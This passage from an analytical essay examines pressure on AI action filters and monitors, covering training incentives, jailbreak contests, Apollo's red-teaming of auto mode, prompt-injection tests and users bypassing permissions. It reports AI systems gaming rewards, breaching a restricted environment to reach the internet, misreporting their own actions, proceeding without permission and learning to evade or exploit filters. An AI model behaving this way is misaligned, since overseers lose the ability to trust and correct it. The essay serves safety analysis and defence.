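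Jackson and colleagues don't describe an action filter as part of this reward. But if Cursor or another developer placed a filter in front of an agent trained this way, the filter's verdicts could still affect the reward through users' reactions. A block that stalls a task may annoy the user, while a harmful action that passes may finish the task and please them. Composer receives feedback within about an hour of suggesting an edit, but a user may not discover harm such as an exposed report until much later.

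The pressure can also come through the developers, and this route is better documented. Baker and colleagues monitored a frontier model in real time, which let them find exploits and bugs in its environment that they could fix during training. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. In September, its monitors flagged a model's access to the live internet within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. OpenAI then paused frontier reinforcement learning to strengthen its safeguards.

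In these cases, the monitor's verdicts changed the training without entering the reward. The effect resembles dropping flagged episodes, because developers fix the exploits the monitor finds, while the ones it misses keep earning reward. Fixing the environment is safer in one respect, because once the loophole is closed, a model can no longer earn reward by using it in a way the monitor would miss.

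Failures in actual use can also influence training. OpenAI trained its long-horizon model further after the incidents, one of which began with a scanner's block, so the scanner's verdict did contribute to later development. The further training was meant to make circumvention less likely. Training of this kind puts pressure on the filter mainly if developers mistake better-hidden circumvention for improvement.

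Developers also choose which models to release. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in OpenAI's internal tests of honesty about its own actions and was more likely to go ahead without permission. OpenAI withheld it, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning. This is a documented case of a developer choosing models by their behavior, though OpenAI based the choice on tests, not on a deployed filter's log.

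Choosing the version with the fewest blocks would put direct pressure on the filter. Suppose one version proposes A 10% of the time and A′ 1%, while another proposes A 2% of the time and A′ 9%. Both try to expose the report in 11% of tasks. The second has a fifth as many blocks and nine times as many misses, so a developer who looks only at the log will prefer it. The limit on best-of-n means that a single choice among eight versions can make any kind of version at most eight times as likely. But at Cursor's fastest pace, a company would make about 1,750 such choices a year, and each new version would build on the last.

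Two other routes are possible, but no developer has documented either for an action filter. A company could train an agent to imitate recorded sessions from which the filter had removed some actions. A model could also learn about a filter from public text. The code for Auto-review is open source, according to Trębacz and colleagues, so later models might see it during pretraining even if OpenAI never used Auto-review's verdicts as a reward.

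### Ways to keep the verdicts out

A developer can use one monitor in training and reserve another for checking the result. Wong and colleagues' held-out judges lost less accuracy than the judge used in training, but they still lost some. If the developer discards every run that the held-out monitor flags and tries again, this selects for runs that pass that monitor too. A few such decisions apply little pressure, since each conveys at most one bit of information, whereas a judge in one of Wong and colleagues' coding runs scores 102,400 attempts.

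In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Mowshowitz argues that developers should keep the methods they use to inspect a model out of its training, because otherwise they can no longer see what the model is doing. He also warns that this rule is harder to follow than it looks.

Excluding blocked sessions from the training data still lets the filter's verdicts affect training, because the verdicts determine which sessions are excluded. Cursor had a similar problem with invalid tool calls when training Composer. It originally discarded examples that contained them, so those examples never received a negative reward, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and treating them as negative.

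If the trainer drops blocked sessions, an agent could learn to get itself blocked when it expects to fail, because a failed task lowers the reward but a blocked action doesn't. To remove the filter's verdicts from training entirely, the developer would have to train only on sessions in which the filter was never active, and so give up much of the data from real use.

Rewarding the agent for stopping or asking addresses persistence directly, but an indiscriminate reward would also teach it to ask when nothing was wrong. In the report example with no filter in training, asking the user would have to earn slightly more than 10 points to become more likely than A at β = 1, and no completed task earns that much. Composer moved toward this behavior when part of its reward depended on the edits it made. It learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, since it received no penalty for code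 it hadn't written. The rate of edits would have dropped sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward.

A more targeted reward would apply only after a block, so the agent would have to encounter blocks in training. A trainer could produce them with a simulated filter, instead of the deployed one, that blocks a random subset of harmful actions. After each block, the trainer would check the effect of what the agent does next. The trainer would reward a safe alternative or a question to the user, and penalize reaching the same harmful effect another way. The agent could learn to respect blocks in general without learning where the deployed filter makes mistakes. Wong and colleagues' result with random errors gives some reason to expect this to work, but their model wrote single answers and never had to continue after a block.

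### OpenAI's rules for training

OpenAI set out guidelines for reinforcement learning on 29 September 2026. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model does not learn to evade monitors that read it. Mowshowitz lists "Prevent training on chain-of-thought" among the headings of OpenAI's post. The guidelines describe what OpenAI thinks developers should do, but they don't show that OpenAI has always done it.

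This separation protects the model's reasoning from optimization pressure, but not its actions. The same guidelines recommend tuning graders to penalize models that exploit their environments, and graders can detect this from the model's actions. Training therefore still shapes the tool calls that a filter such as auto mode's classifier relies on, since that classifier reads only tool calls and the user's messages. The guidelines also recommend live monitoring that can alert a person and automatically pause a run, so the monitors still affect training.

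Trębacz and colleagues do not say whether Auto-review's verdicts enter Codex's training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that OpenAI evaluates during training how well monitors can detect unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions. A model must pass a safety review before each new stage of use. If a poor result in those evaluations can hold a model back, OpenAI is selecting for models whose unsafe behavior its monitors can detect. That is desirable as long as the models that score well are also easy to monitor outside the test.

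Mowshowitz wants OpenAI to treat an attempt at misconduct as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. This would give developers a more accurate count of misconduct than counting only completed harm. The count would become less reliable if they used it repeatedly to choose between models, because a model that hides its attempts would also have fewer recorded incidents.

Outside assessors may soon provide evidence on the second premise. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four organizations on November 16. Apollo Research will assess the claim that training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covertly working against their developers' intentions. A team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI, with access to selected training checkpoints, relevant training data, behavior that monitors flagged and records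 of interventions in training. The intervention records could show whether a monitor's alert led someone to change a training run. Apollo plans to publish a report on training incentives. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable.

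## People who probe, override or loosen the filter

People put pressure on an action filter even when its verdicts are never used in training. Some want to cause the harm the filter is meant to prevent. Most just want to finish their work, but they can weaken the filter more than an attacker can, because they control its settings.

### Four kinds of human pressure

In the example of the agent that has to deliver a report, the four kinds look like this.

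| Person | What the person does | What the person wants | Aims at the harmful effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Submits requests until the filter misses one | The report exposed | Yes |
| Outsider | Plants instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads | The report exposed | Yes |
| User after a false block | Asks again in other words | The report delivered safely | No |
| User tired of interruptions | Allows whole classes of commands, or turns the filter off | Fewer interruptions | No |

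Red-teamers, whom a developer pays or invites to attack its system, search as adversaries do but report a miss instead of using it.

An adversary matters only if they can't turn the filter off. Someone who wants to delete files on their own computer can do it without an agent, so they have no reason to trick Claude Code's classifier. In its March 2026 account of auto mode, Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: overeager behavior, honest mistakes, planted instructions, and a model with goals of its own. The list doesn't include hostile users, and the classifier relies on the user's messages to decide what the user has authorized. Adversaries are a bigger concern when one party sets up the filter and another talks to the agent, as in customer service.

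An outsider needs the agent to carry out the search, so the search ends if the agent recognizes the planted text and returns to the user's task.

A user who rephrases a request after a false block is trying to get around a block that prevented no harm, so success does not count as a nearest-unblocked action. A user who widens permissions stops the filter from checking some actions, rather than searching for a gap in it. The agent can then expose the report by the original route, A, and doesn't need to find A′, the route that the filter misses.

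### What people carry from one attempt to the next

People can abandon a whole strategy, remember what failed last week, and tell others what worked. When software resamples, it draws from the same distribution every time, and an agent that replans usually loses its record of blocked actions when the session ends.

A public contest offers some evidence that people get better at beating a filter with practice. Constitutional Classifiers are filters that check what a chatbot reads and writes for dangerous scientific content, rather than checking an agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent up to a week trying to get a guarded model to answer eight forbidden questions. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days. If each success had been equally likely on any of the seven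 days, the chance of all four falling on the last two would be (2/7)⁴, or 0.7%. Learning is a natural explanation, but the late successes could also reflect the time it takes to get through eight questions and the cash prizes Anthropic announced on the third day.

Even people who learn nothing from their failures become more likely to get past the filter as they make more attempts, as software does when it resamples. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

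People who learn from failed attempts get past the filter sooner. If each failure raises the next attempt's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 45%, compared with 9.5% if the attempts are independent.

When people share what they know, their attempts stop being independent, and the effect depends on what they share.

| 1,000 attempts, one after another | Chance of at least one success | Average number of successes |
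|---|---|---|
| Independent | 63% | 1 |
| Everyone copies the same untested idea | 0.1% | 1 |
| Everyone repeats the first success | 63% | 368 |
| The same, but the developer closes each gap after ten uses | 63% | about 10 |

If everyone copies one idea, they all succeed or fail together. If everyone learns of the first success, attempt k succeeds whenever somebody has found a gap by then, which has probability 1 − 0.999ᵏ. Over 1,000 attempts, this gives an expected 368 successes. Sharing a success doesn't change the chance of a first miss but greatly increases how often people exploit it, so a developer has much to gain by closing gaps quickly. Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged throughout the contest, but writes that in real use it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger them and update the classifiers when it finds a weakness.

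### How much effort experts need

The best records of human effort also come from content filters. Testers usually look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to all or most of the forbidden questions on a list. Before the contest, Anthropic ran a bounty program that offered up to $15,000 for one. Over two months, 183 participants found none in an estimated 3,000 hours or more, but the prototype they attacked refused too many harmless questions to be practical. Contest participants spent about 3,700 hours in total and held more than 300,000 chats. One of the four who succeeded had a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic considered another's borderline universal.

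In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report tests of four versions of the system. They count a finding as high-risk if the attack gets answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk findings | Findings per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks found in the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
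| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Judges each answer together with its question | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1, after 100 hours |
| The same, in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | None |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | None |

The trend is encouraging, but the last row is based on a single finding. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 findings on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which is doubtful because people can learn from their failures. "None" also covers only participants in the program. Experts outside it found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

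The single finding against the production version took 30 hours, while all participants together spent about 1,736 hours. The 30-hour figure is more relevant to a developer worried about one skilled and lucky attacker, and the total is more relevant to one who expects many attackers.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to get past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to get past the second's, with attacks that worked about equally well. Part of the difference is that the expert used a publicly known jailbreak on the first model but had to develop a new one for the second.

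The effort also varies greatly within a single model. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's testing, puts it at about five hours for biological misuse on one model, and the trends report says other kinds of harmful request took much less. AISI attributes strong safeguards mainly to the work companies put into them. More capable models were barely more robust, with capability explaining about 10% of the variation. Hours of human effort may become a less informative measure as attackers automate the search. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

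These hours can't be applied directly to an action filter. A content filter can make an attack less useful even when it fails to stop it. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with two attacks that got past the previous generation of content filters. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. They still expect attackers to find versions that reduce accuracy less. An attacker who gets an action past an action filter may lose nothing, because a report that leaves by a second route is just as complete.

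Feedback also differs. Anthropic notes that the contest was easier than a real attack because an automated grader told participants how good each answer was, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. But an adversary who works directly with an agent can often see at once whether an action ran and what it did.

### Apollo Research's test of auto mode

Apollo Research attacked an action filter directly in a two-week pilot on auto mode. Apollo wanted to develop a method for testing monitors of coding agents, according to its report *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026). It inserted harmful steps of varying severity into real coding sessions. It also used fixed benchmarks and a dynamic form of testing from AI control, the study of how to use agents safely even if they might be hostile.

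Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, along with its recommendations. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo tested the new version on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw. Anthropic reports that the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

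This is better than the endless patching in Yudkowsky's story, because a fix based on one set of attacks halved the misses on another. But both versions of the classifier faced the same attacks, so the comparison doesn't show how many new gaps an attacker would find by studying the stronger version.

The newly missed attacks also suggest a limit to this kind of improvement. If m is the miss rate before a round of hardening, the held-out results imply a miss rate afterwards of

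0.5m + 0.02(1 − m).

The fix lowers a miss rate of 12% to about 8%. At a miss rate of 3.8%, it would cause the filter to miss as many new attacks as it newly catches, so further rounds with the same effect would never bring the rate below that. One pilot isn't enough to establish that later rounds would have the same effect. Still, developers who count only the attacks a fix newly catches will overestimate their progress.

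Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were designed to find failures and were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Anthropic doesn't say how the hardening affected false blocks.

Apollo's lessons for developers describe some trade-offs that make such a filter hard to fix. A filter can block a risky change when the agent first makes it, or wait until the agent runs or publishes it. Blocking early stops work that might never have done harm, while waiting leaves only a few chances to intervene. More information helps a filter judge an action, but it also raises costs and opens another route for planted instructions to reach the filter. Anthropic's fix may therefore have given the classifier more useful information while leaving it somewhat more exposed to planted instructions.

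Apollo plans to repeat such campaigns when developers release new versions of their monitors or when models become riskier. AISI has also been testing the internal monitors of frontier AI companies and published early lessons in July 2026.

### Instructions planted by outsiders

Outsiders usually learn less from a block than adversarial users do. The filter's verdict goes to the agent and the user, so an outsider may see only that the stolen data never arrived. But outsiders can test an attack on another model or on their own copy of the product first.

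Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test this kind of attack. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each and didn't show them to Anthropic beforehand. Outside a test, a successful attack would have done irreversible harm to the user, such as leaking sensitive data or enabling financial fraud.

| Agent and models | Attacks that succeeded with the filter | Attacks that succeeded without it |
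|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The zero is little evidence of how well auto mode's classifier works, because the models themselves resisted nearly all of the attacks. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, it corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts, which left the filter almost nothing to stop. In Codex, successes fell from 137 to 42 out of 720, which is much clearer evidence that a filter helps, although Codex's sandbox may have contributed.

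The zero success rate also has a margin of error. If all 720 runs for a model were independent, the true rate would be below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But the ten runs of each scenario tend to end the same way, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises that limit to about 4%. Even the higher limit applies only to the kinds of attack Trajectory Labs chose.

Trajectory Labs had optimized its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models tested. Every model therefore faced attacks designed for a different one, but a determined outsider would adapt an attack to the actual target. The comparison with Codex is also limited because OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and because the test left out the safeguards built into both companies' browser extensions.

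Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that was not among the 72 scenarios. According to the blog post *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, its main version worked in three of five runs. That result is compatible with a true success rate from 23% to 88%, and Rehberger cautions against reading his figures as a general rate. A filter can stop every attack in a fixed test and still fail most of the time against a new attack designed later.

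### When a user asks again

After a block, a user can tell the agent to go ahead or repeat the request more specifically. In auto mode, this is the intended way to resolve a soft block, because a user who names the exact branches to delete has given the missing consent.

A user may not know whether a block was false, but past experience may suggest that it was. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and auto mode misses 17% of harmful actions and falsely blocks 0.4% of harmless ones, the error rates Anthropic first published. For every million actions, it then correctly blocks 830 and falsely blocks about 4,000. About five out of six blocks are false, so a user who overrides every block is usually right. If one action in 100 is harmful, about two thirds of blocks are correct, and overriding every block is much more dangerous.

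Users can defeat a correct block without wanting any harm. Someone who replies "yes, do whatever it takes" gives vague approval, which the classifier tends to mistake for consent. If that doesn't work, they may try other wordings until one does. They are then searching over their own messages instead of the agent's actions, and when the search succeeds, the blocked action runs unchanged.

Apollo's second lesson is that a monitor needs a user's informed consent but can't keep interrupting tasks that run for hours or days. Users would be less likely to approve reflexively if the monitor asked them to confirm the specific effect, such as who can open the report, instead of asking a general question.

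Neither of Anthropic's accounts of auto mode gives figures for how often users repeat a request after a block. To measure the danger, a developer would also need to know how often the action then ran and how often it did harm. Without the rate of harm, a high rate of repeated requests could mean either that users are defeating the filter or that they are correcting its mistakes.

Nothing a user writes can lift a hard block, such as the one on sending code or secrets to an external destination. To get past it, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Switching modes takes only one keyboard shortcut, but the classifier then stops checking everything else too.

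### When a user widens permissions

Many users had loosened Claude Code's checks before auto mode became the default. The figures Anthropic published in August 2026 are mostly about manual approval, where a person sees a prompt before each command.

- Users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March.
- 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.
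- 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
- 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

By Anthropic's count, 5% of the rules allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost any code. Auto mode ignores rules this broad but leaves them in the settings file, so they apply again when the user changes modes. Anthropic says its list of rules to ignore can't be complete.

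Bypassing can do more damage than a filter's own errors. Suppose a quarter of sessions bypass all checks, auto mode guards the rest and misses 17% of harmful actions, and such actions are equally common in both groups. The share that gets through is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.17 ≈ 38%.

A stricter filter could let more harmful actions through overall by annoying more users into turning it off. If a strict filter misses 5% of harmful actions but users bypass it in a quarter of sessions, 29% get through. Even a perfect filter would let through 25% at that bypass rate. A filter that misses 17% but is bypassed in only a tenth of sessions also lets through 25%. These bypass rates are assumptions, but companies do plan around the effect. Gusto, for example, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks.

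### How closely people review commands

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people approve carelessly, since most commands are harmless. To test how closely they look, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did nothing.)

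The testers refused the command in only 143 cases, or 13.6%, compared with auto mode's 89%. The two sets of verdicts overlapped as follows.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the developers had required approval from both auto mode and a tester, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone. Adding a tester helped little because the testers refused only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with about 15% of those it caught.

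Testers also became less attentive over a session. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed the same. A human filter can weaken with use even when nobody is searching for its gaps.

The study probably underestimates careful users. The testers worked in a test environment with no code of their own to lose, and each saw only one dangerous command. Real sessions showed the same pattern, though less strongly. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. But users chose their own modes, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain some of the gap.

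These results matter for auto mode because its safeguard after three consecutive blocks is to return to manual approval. A person then decides just when the agent may be pushing hardest for a harmful action. That person may pay more attention to a prompt that follows several blocks than to the fiftieth routine one. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts, so they do scrutinize some requests. Anthropic doesn't report how often they reject prompts that follow a series of blocks.
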